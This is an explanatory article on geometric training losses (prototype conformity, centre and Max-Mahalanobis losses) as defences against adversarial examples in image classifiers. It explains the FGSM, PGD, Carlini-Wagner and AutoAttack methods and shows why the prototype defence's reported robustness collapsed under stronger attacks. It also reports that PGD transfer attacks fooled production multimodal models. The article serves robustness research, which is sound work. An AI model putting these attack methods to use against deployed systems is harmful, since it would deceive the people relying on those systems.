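# Prototype, hypersphere and margin-based training as a defence against adversarial examples

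## Adversarial examples, feature space and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition the change is often too small for a person to notice. One family of defences changes only the training loss and does not train the network on attacked images. The new loss pulls the hidden-layer representations of each class towards a point that stands for the class, called a prototype or class centre, and pushes different classes apart. Some versions fix the centres on a hypersphere, and others require a minimum margin between classes.

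These defences increase the distance between classes in the network's feature space, but an attacker changes the input. Whether the added distance protects against such changes has to be tested experimentally, and the results have depended heavily on the attack used.

### Perturbation budgets

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole picture, so a claim of robustness comes with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Most work measures that change in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm matches human judgement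 of similarity perfectly, but they used these norms because earlier work had.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers in total. The standard ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, which allows each number to change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. Papers also write this budget as 8 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so results under the two budgets are not comparable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, the usual ℓ∞ budget is much larger, at 0.3.

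Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, so it depends on how strong the attack is. Carlini and Wagner note that one can either prove a lower bound on a network's robustness or build attacks that give an upper bound. A weak attack gives a high upper bound, which is little evidence that the network is robust.

### A classifier as a comparison of distances

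A typical image classifier consists of a feature map φ followed by a linear layer. The feature map turns an input x into a vector of hidden activations z = φ(x), called the features of x. The linear layer gives each class k a score, or logit, w_k·z + b_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y.

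No class centre appears in this description, but one is there implicitly. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so one may choose any vector v, add v·z to every logit, and call μ_k = w_k + v the centre of class k. Now expand the squared distance from the features to that centre:

−½‖z − μ_k‖² = −½‖z‖² + μ_k·z − ½‖μ_k‖²

The term −½‖z‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The rest agrees with the original logits, up to a shared constant, if b_k + ½‖μ_k‖² takes the same value for every class. That requirement is a set of linear equations in v, and it has a solution whenever the class weight vectors are linearly independent, which takes at least as many feature dimensions as classes. The classifier's probabilities are then exactly

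p_k = exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−½‖z − μ_j‖²)

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) state this as a theorem in *Occam's model*. It extends a result from *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, in which Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) proved that a softmax network assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre. Conversely, *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) starts from squared distances to prototypes c_k and derives a linear layer with weights 2c_k and biases −c_k·c_k. A prototype classifier and an ordinary one can therefore compute the same function, and the defences differ in where their losses place the features.

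In the distance form, the cross-entropy for an input of class y is

½‖z − μ_y‖² + log Σ_j exp(−½‖z − μ_j‖²)

and only differences between squared distances affect it. With two classes, features at squared distances 2 and 10 from the two centres incur exactly the same loss as features at 102 and 110. Hess and colleagues describe the resulting regions as cones: a point's distance from its centre makes no difference to the prediction as long as the point stays in the right cone. They add a practical wrinkle. Many networks end their feature map with an activation function that outputs no negative numbers, while the implied centres may have negative coordinates, so the features might never get close to them.

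Ordinary training does not directly require tight clusters, and the geometric defences add this requirement. They all rest on the intuition that if the features of each class form a compact cluster, and the clusters are far apart, a small change to the input should not move a point from one cluster to another.

For clustering to give robustness, a small change to the input has to produce only a small change in the features, and a clustering loss doesn't guarantee that. Hess and colleagues' lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction divides the gap in feature space by the feature map's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already warned of the problem in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Computer vision researchers had been using distance between convolutional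 features to approximate perceptual distance, and adversarial examples showed that this approximation was flawed, because images that look identical can have quite different features.

### The basic attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the way small changes add up across many inputs. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, and let m be the average absolute value of the weights. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same method to work on neural networks because these contain many nearly linear parts.

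Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a plain softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test digits. FGSM is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's weights and gradients.

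One large step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image need not describe the loss further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker

1. starts from a random point within the budget around the original image;
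2. computes the gradient there and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss;
3. clips any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3, and often reruns the whole procedure from new random points, counting the model as fooled if any run succeeds.

Measured robustness depends on how much computation the attack uses. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under an attack that took 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under one that took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

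Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class t. It minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a floor that is normally zero. Once t has the highest logit, f stops contributing and only the size of δ is left to reduce. A change of variables through the tanh function keeps all pixels in the valid range without clipping. The attacker runs gradient descent for a fixed c, uses a form of binary search to find the smallest c that still yields a misclassification, and tries several starting points.

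Carlini and Wagner chose logits over probabilities after comparing seven objective functions. Cross-entropy, the most popular at the time, performed worst. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They tested their attacks on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time.

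An attacker without the target model's weights can still use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another model, the source, and applies it to the target. In a query attack, the attacker searches for an adversarial example by repeatedly querying the target, seeing only its outputs. Transfer attacks remain a problem for deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public image encoders, mostly at ε = 8/255, and fooled production models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

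### Adversarial training

The main alternative to the geometric defences is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, because random changes, unlike an attacker's, mostly cancel out.

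Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each training step approximates this by running PGD on a batch of images and then updating the weights on the perturbed images. The strength of the inner attack matters, because networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

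The CIFAR-10 network trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reaches 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with lower clean accuracy. It also took more computation, since seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network for every batch. Later variants have gone well beyond 45.8%, but it was the figure to beat when most of the geometric defences appeared, and a loss that matched it without the attack steps would have saved considerable computation.

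### Gradient masking

A defence can score well against FGSM and PGD without removing any adversarial examples, by making the gradients useless to the attacker. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at one leading conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially, within the budgets set in the original papers.

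They list several signs that an evaluation has run into masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- Transfer or query attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success. Mądry and colleagues give the reason why it should: once each pixel may move by more than half its range, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey.
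- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes the first two checks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, compared with 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy. Athalye and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training does not mask gradients. However, they warn that the list of checks may not cover every case, so passing them does not rule out gradient masking.

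Geometric defences can mask gradients by enlarging the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and that finite-precision arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision. On one CIFAR-10 model, they found that the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate and that PGD became effective only after they divided the logits by a constant. If a classifier's logits are negative squared distances to centres, doubling the scale of the feature space, centres included, leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the gaps between logits four times as large. Greater separation can therefore make a cross-entropy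 attack fail without moving the decision boundary in input space.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a large step size, 2ε, and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. This avoids using a fixed step size, a common reason PGD fails.

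The second attack in AutoAttack runs APGD on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. In its basic form, this is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and negated. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

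The third, targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, whereas APGD looks for any misclassification within the budget. It too tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a query attack that uses no gradients. It proposes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Using several attacks together matters because each one performs poorly on some models. On the model where it did worst, APGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and under 12 for APGD on the logit ratio. Even attacks with similar overall success often fool the model on different images, so the combination fools it on more images than any of them alone.

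The 2020 evaluation that introduced AutoAttack changed how people read the earlier literature. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, including several geometric defences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the AutoAttack result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD to obtain. The most robust defences were generally variations on adversarial training, although the most robust MNIST model came from a method that trains for provable guarantees.

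### Sound evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. It was proposed as a minimal test and remains one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses an algorithm to choose the attacks and their running times, and tests the resulting ensembles on 45 leading RobustBench defences. These ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they found a lower robust accuracy than any previously reported. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation instead of testing one fixed budget.

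A good AutoAttack score is therefore not enough to show that a defence is robust. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the advice of a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues to use a diverse set of attacks, verify that they have converged, and include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. For a classifier that compares distances to prototypes, an obvious adaptive attack follows the gradient of those distances directly and bypasses the softmax.

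Adversarially trained models need equally careful evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with an accompanying test suite, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, can show gradient masking under some choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

Some methods try to estimate robustness from geometry instead of running attacks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested a version of this idea on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Durgule recorded how the loss rose during PGD and how closely successive gradients aligned. Both measures were similar across adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially, and the number of steps until the first misclassification distinguished the models better. The study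 is small and concerns the geometry of the loss, so it does not directly test class clusters. *Auto-ART* also describes a proposed robustness score that needs no attack and runs about 30 times faster than PGD. The score is based on the separation of classes in feature space, so it assumes the link between separation and robustness that the geometric defences have to demonstrate.

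## The prototype conformity loss in hidden layers

The prototype conformity loss gathers the features of each class around a learned prototype and moves the classes apart, at several depths of a network at once. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They attribute adversarial examples mainly to the closeness of different classes in the learned feature space, which lets a small perturbation move an image's features into the wrong class. Their defence keeps an ordinary network with a softmax output and adds this loss to its training. The network kept a good part of its accuracy under the attacks they ran. Stronger attacks later removed almost all of it, which the form of the loss partly explains.

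### The loss term by term

Write z for the features of an image of class y, c_j for the prototype of class j, and K for the number of classes. For one image the loss is

L_PC = ‖z − c_y‖ − 1/(K−1) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖z − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

It contains three kinds of distance:

- ‖z − c_y‖ runs from the features to their own prototype. It has a plus sign, so training shortens it and pulls the features in.
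- ‖z − c_j‖ runs from the features to the prototype of another class. It has a minus sign, so training lengthens it and pushes the features away from the other classes.
- ‖c_y − c_j‖ runs from one prototype to another and does not involve the image's features. It acts only on the prototypes, which are trainable parameters like the network's weights, and drives them apart.

The network minimises the sum of this loss and the usual cross-entropy. The attracting term comes from the centre loss, an earlier method that face-recognition researchers use to cluster features. Mustafa and colleagues added the repelling terms, which the centre loss lacks.

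The loss only weakly pulls back a feature that has moved past its own prototype, away from the others. If two classes have prototypes at +1 and −1 on a line, a feature of the first class has a loss of 0 − 2 − 2 = −4 at +1 and 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 at +5. Beyond +1, each further step lengthens both distances equally, so the loss does nothing to bring the feature back. With more classes, some of the pull remains. If ten prototypes are at equal distances from one another, the nine pushes cancel about three quarters of the pull on a feature that has just moved past its own prototype, directly away from the others, and they cancel more of it further out.

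The journal version goes further in this direction. In *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020) square all the distances. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is then

2(z − c_y) − 2/(K−1) · Σ_{j≠y} (z − c_j) = 2(c̄ − c_y)

where c̄ is the mean of the other classes' prototypes. The features z have dropped out. Gradient descent pushes every feature of class y in the same direction, from c̄ towards c_y and on past it, with the same force wherever the feature happens to be. In the two-class example the squared loss is −4z − 4, which falls without limit as z grows. If the network optimised exactly this formula, any compactness in its clusters would have to come from somewhere else in the training.

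The classifier can assign an image to the class of the nearest prototype or use the ordinary softmax layer. Mustafa and colleagues found that the two performed equally well and used the softmax in their evaluations. They describe each class as having a ball around its prototype, and would treat an image whose features lie outside every ball as adversarial. But the loss does not include a radius, and their published nearest-prototype rule assigns every image a class, however far its features lie from the prototypes.

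### Auxiliary branches and two-stage training

Applied only to the last hidden layer, the loss would reach the early layers only through all the later ones. Mustafa and colleagues therefore attach auxiliary branches, which are short side paths that turn the activations at an intermediate depth into a feature vector of their own. Their CIFAR network is a ResNet-110, a convolutional network about 110 layers deep, which they divide into a few numbered blocks and also call "layers". The prototype loss acts at three places:

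- after block 3, where a branch averages each channel over the image and passes the result through a fully connected layer with 512 outputs;
- after block 4, where the branch consists of the averaging alone;
- at block 5, a fully connected layer with 1,024 units just before the classifier.

Each place where the prototype loss is applied has its own set of prototypes. The total loss is the cross-entropy at the output plus the three prototype losses. Mustafa and colleagues argue that this arrangement keeps gradients from vanishing on their way to the early layers and acts as a regulariser there. The branches are used only in training, since the prediction comes from the softmax at the end of the main path.

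Training has two stages. On CIFAR, the network trains for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on cross-entropy alone, then for 300 epochs on the joint loss, updating the prototypes after each weight update. On MNIST, the first stage takes 50 epochs. Mustafa and colleagues explain on their code page that the first stage is meant to make clusters form faster.

The method avoids attack steps during training, but each epoch still takes about four times as long as with plain cross-entropy (102.9 seconds against 25.9 in the journal version). Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs roughly eight times the passes of ordinary training, so this method is perhaps twice as fast per epoch.

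### The margin condition

Mustafa and colleagues support the loss with a geometric argument about what they call the adversarial polytope of an image. This is the set of all features that the network can produce from the image within the budget:

P_ε(x) = { φ(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here φ is the feature map, and the set need not be convex or have flat sides. The paper's Proposition 1 states that attacks succeed less often when the sets belonging to images of different classes overlap less. Let λ be the largest distance from the centre of such a set to the edge of a convex region that encloses it. Proposition 2 guarantees that if the two closest samples of different classes are separated by a margin m > 2λ, the decision boundary is robust to every perturbation within the budget ε.

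The assumption is that a ball of radius λ around each image's features contains the features of every attacked version of that image. If the centres of two balls are more than 2λ apart, the balls do not touch, and a decision boundary can run between them. This conditional argument is sound, provided that the trained classifier puts its boundary in the gap.

The loss, however, has no influence on λ, which measures roughly how far the features can move under attack. L_PC uses only distances among prototypes and the features of unperturbed images, so it never involves φ(x + δ). A network could map every training image exactly to its prototype, and its features could still jump from one prototype to another when the input changes by less than ε. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, λ can be as large as Lε, and nothing in the training keeps L small. Bounding L or computing the loss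 on perturbed images as well as clean ones could control λ, but the prototype conformity loss on its own does neither. Mustafa and colleagues report no measurement of λ for the networks they trained.

The loss can increase m in a way that increases λ by the same factor, so more training won't necessarily satisfy the condition. Enough training would eventually satisfy it if λ stayed fixed while m increased.

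### Separation by scaling alone

We return to the two prototypes at +1 and −1, with a clean feature at +1, and assume that the worst perturbation within the budget moves this feature to −0.2. We then multiply the features and the prototypes by ten.

| | Original scale | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | +1 and −1 | +10 and −10 |
| Clean feature | +1 | +10 |
| Loss on the clean image | −4 | −40 |
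| Feature under the worst attack | −0.2 | −2 |
| λ | 1.2 | 12 |
| Margin m | 2 | 20 |
| Margin condition m > 2λ | fails (2 < 2.4) | fails (20 < 24) |
| Nearest prototype under attack | wrong class | wrong class |

The loss has improved from −4 to −40 and the classes are ten times as far apart, yet the same perturbation still fools the classifier. Rescaling lowers the loss because the loss depends on absolute distances, but it does not change the ratio of m to λ, which is what matters for robustness. With the squared distances of the journal version, the loss falls even more, from −8 to −800.

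A real network can do this simply by multiplying the weights and biases of the layer that produces the features by ten, scaling the prototypes to match, and dividing the weights of the softmax layer by ten. This leaves every logit unchanged for both clean and attacked images. Because the factor can be arbitrarily large, the prototype loss has no minimum. The cross-entropy doesn't limit the growth, since it depends only on the logits. In practice, any limit on the scale comes from something outside the printed loss, such as the finite number of epochs.

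If the softmax layer keeps its weights while the features grow, the logits grow too, and the cross-entropy gradient can vanish as Croce and Hein described. With two classes, if the correct logit exceeds the other by 100, the gradient is multiplied by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is below the smallest normal single-precision number.

Pictures of well-separated features are therefore weak evidence of robustness. The journal version plots two-dimensional features drifting apart during training, and Mustafa and colleagues write in the caption that the growing distance between prototypes results in "a guaranteed robustness against adversarial attacks". Proposition 2 doesn't support this without a value for λ, and rescaling alone would also move the prototypes apart. The example doesn't prove that the trained networks improved their loss only by rescaling. Some of the separation may have made them more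 robust, but measuring how much requires attacking them.

### What the original attacks found

Mustafa and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without adversarial examples. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary softmax network under PGD.

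| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.53 | 31.1 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 91.32 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 90.45 | 67.7 | 27.2 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 71.90 | 56.9 | 25.9 | 0.17 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 94.36 | 69.3 | 33.7 | 9.6 |

The gain on CIFAR-10, from practically nothing to 27.2%, cost about a third of a point of clean accuracy. The gain on CIFAR-100 cost less than one point. Adversarial training had never been that cheap in clean accuracy, which explains the appeal of the method. (The paper's headline figure for CIFAR-10, 46.7%, belongs to a variant that also trains on adversarial examples.)

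Even on these numbers, the loss alone did not match adversarial training under PGD. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues report 39.3% accuracy for their network and 48.5% for that of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST at ε = 0.15, the figures are 62.5% and 93.7%. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the prototype loss did slightly better than adversarial training, with 72.5% against 71.6%. So the prototype network did well against a single large step and much worse against several small ones. Its accuracy falls by 40 points between FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.03, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 10 points between FGSM and a 20-step PGD at a similar budget. A gap that wide suggests that the loss surface bends sharply within the budget, in which case an attack with more steps might well do more damage.

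Mustafa and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 37.3%. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget and its success depended on the constant c in its objective. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.7% with c = 0.1 and 29.1% with c = 10.

The original evaluation included a test of how the prototype loss performs at different depths. When the loss was applied to a single block, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose with depth, from 0.01% at block 1 to 8.0% at block 2, 10.5% at block 3, 11.9% at block 4 and 13.6% at block 5, the last hidden layer. Using blocks 4 and 5 together gave 20.7%, and adding block 3 gave 27.2%. Applying the loss at block 1 cut clean accuracy to 74.3%. Mustafa and colleagues explain that the first layers cannot yet separate images by class, so a clustering loss has little class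 information to use.

Half of the measured robustness thus came from the intermediate branches, although the classifier uses only the last layer. The margin argument applied to the last layer alone doesn't predict this. Clustering at an intermediate depth may leave the later blocks with less separation to perform, so that they stretch distances less and λ shrinks. The three extra losses may also only have made the network harder for a short attack to handle. Comparing accuracies under one such attack cannot distinguish these explanations.

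A comparison in the journal version, which keeps the three-branch design but swaps in other losses, has a similar ambiguity. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 6.9% with the centre loss, which only pulls features towards their class centres. It was 24.5% with the contrastive loss, which pushes pairs of images from different classes apart until they reach a set margin. The triplet loss, which requires each image to be closer to an image of its own class than to one of another class by a set margin, gave 25.5%, and the prototype loss gave 27.2%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 6.1%, 9.0%, 9.1% and 25.9%, in the same order. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the prototype loss's higher accuracy to its explicit repulsion. But the contrastive and triplet losses stop acting once they reach their margins and the prototype loss never does, so the loss with the highest accuracy is also the one with no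 limit on scale.

### How strong those attacks were

The PGD attack in the 2019 paper took ten steps of size ε/10, so it could move a pixel by at most ε, and that far only if the gradient kept the same sign throughout. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so a pixel that starts near one end of its allowed range may have to move almost 2ε to reach the other. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for training could cover 1.75 times the budget. The journal version of the 2019 paper also reports ten steps but gives the step size as ε/4, with results identical to the decimal, so one of the two descriptions is presumably a mistake.

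Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They observed that iterative attacks beat FGSM, that accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows, and that black-box attacks do less damage than white-box ones. They also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the learned prototypes and maximises the sum of the cross-entropy and prototype losses instead of the cross-entropy alone. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly, from 27.2% to 27.09% under PGD and from 32.6% to 31.29% under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start.

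That test's objective was adaptive but not well aimed. An attacker needs to move the features into any one wrong class. The prototype loss averages over all the wrong classes, so maximising it draws the features towards nine prototypes at once. With the squared distances of the journal version, the prototype part of the gradient at the features points towards the mean of those nine, where there may be no class. A better attack would target one wrong class at a time and reduce the correct class's lead over it. Mustafa and colleagues also describe no change to the number of steps, so a failure of the optimisation in the standard test would have carried over to the adaptive one.

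### The re-evaluation with AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested the defence with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 0.28% (28 of the 10,000 test images), compared with the reported 32.32%. Models near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard reach about 71% at the same ε.

The appendix to their paper includes separate runs of plain PGD on the same network, which help locate the fault in the original test. PGD in the table uses 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss with five restarts.

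| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, step size ε/10 | 17.04 |
| PGD, step size ε/4 | 13.79 |
| PGD, step size 2ε | 4.39 |
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 8.16 |
| APGD on cross-entropy, five restarts | 4.48 |
| Targeted APGD on the logit ratio | 1.13 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.71 |
| AutoAttack (all four attacks) | 0.28 |

Extra steps and restarts at the original step size removed much of the reported robustness, but 17% remained. Larger steps reduced that to about 4%. Targeting specific wrong classes removed most of the rest. APGD on the logit ratio left 4.54% when untargeted and 1.13% when targeted.

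Oversized logits do not seem to have been the main obstacle, even though the loss allows them. If they had been, switching to the logit ratio, which rescaling cannot affect, should have made PGD effective at the small step size. Instead, it left accuracy at 22.16%, higher than the 17.04% with cross-entropy. The shape of the loss surface is a more likely cause. For some other defences where steps of 2ε worked best, Croce and Hein suspected that training had made the surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, so that PGD with huge steps acted as a kind of informed random search. PGD also worked best with huge steps against the prototype network, although the network had passed its authors' own checks for gradient masking.

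In their appendix, Croce and Hein list the network they attacked as a publicly available ResNet-110. They do not say whether its training included adversarial examples, though they note for two other defences that they tested versions with and without adversarial training. The reported figure of 32.32% does not settle the question, because it matches no PGD result for CIFAR-10 in the original paper. AutoAttack's developers caution in its documentation (copied on Ecosyste.ms) that a "reported" accuracy may come from a subset of the test set or from a different model trained with the same defence.

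The network Croce and Hein attacked was probably trained with the prototype loss alone, though no source confirms this. They measured its clean accuracy at 89.16%, close to the 89.55% that Mustafa and colleagues list on their code page for a network with 31.10% accuracy under PGD. The code page keeps adversarial training in separate scripts, and the adversarially trained versions in the paper had higher clean accuracy, at 91.28% and 91.89%. If so, the 0.28% applies only to the loss by itself, and how the adversarially trained variant would have performed is unknown.

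The result also indirectly provides the missing measurement of λ. AutoAttack changed the prediction on 99.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For each changed prediction, a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel was enough to move the features across the decision boundary, whatever distance training had put between the classes.

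## The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss and its fixed class centres

The prototype conformity loss has no minimum, because a network can always lower it by moving its prototypes further apart. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss prevents this by fixing the class centres before training, as far apart as a sphere of a given radius allows. The network then learns only to bring each image's features to the centre for its class. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that a network trained this way still classified about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under 50-step PGD, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Two other teams later reduced its accuracy under attack to below half a per cent.

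### The losses it builds on

The centre loss comes from face recognition. Wen, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2016 in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. For an image of class y with features z, it is

L_C = ½‖z − c_y‖²

where c_y is an estimate of the class's mean feature, which the training updates with every batch. A network could bring this loss to zero by sending all features and all centres to the origin, so it has to be combined with the ordinary cross-entropy. The cross-entropy keeps the classes apart, the centre loss keeps each one compact, and training has to trade one against the other. The two terms also use different centres. A softmax layer has implied centres of its own, and nothing makes them coincide with the c_y.

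Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, wanted both terms to measure distance in the same way. Their large-margin Gaussian mixture loss assumes that the features of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution with a trainable mean μ_k and a trainable spread along each feature axis. Let d_k be half the squared distance from z to μ_k, measured in units of that spread. Apart from terms that depend only on the spreads, the loss is

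−log [ exp(−(1+α)d_y) / ( exp(−(1+α)d_y) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−d_k) ) ] + λ·d_y

The first term is a cross-entropy that multiplies the distance to the correct class's mean by 1+α, so the correct class has to score higher than the others by a margin. The second term rewards features that are likely under their class's Gaussian. If every Gaussian has unit variance and all classes are equally common, the second term equals the centre loss plus a constant. Its weight λ is unrelated to the feature displacement in the previous section.

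Wan and colleagues claimed that their loss makes adversarial examples easier to detect, not that it stops them. Under FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3, their network misclassified 81.6% of the images, compared with 84.9% for softmax and 85.5% for the centre loss. But the attacked images land where the likelihood is low, so a detector can threshold the likelihood. This detector had an equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally frequent) of 3.1%, compared with 10.2% with the centre loss and 37.7% with softmax. FGSM does not aim for regions of high likelihood, however. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could optimise the likelihood too, and a one-step attempt raised the equal error rate to 4.3%. They did not try an iterative attack. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), a later paper on the same loss, goes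 further and argues that the symmetric feature space itself makes the model more robust.

The third predecessor used fixed class centres. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, began with an idealised problem in which the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian centred on the class mean, with the same spread for every class. When the means are well separated, the average distance from an input to the boundary with another class is close to half the distance between the two means. The most robust arrangement therefore maximises the smallest distance between any two means.

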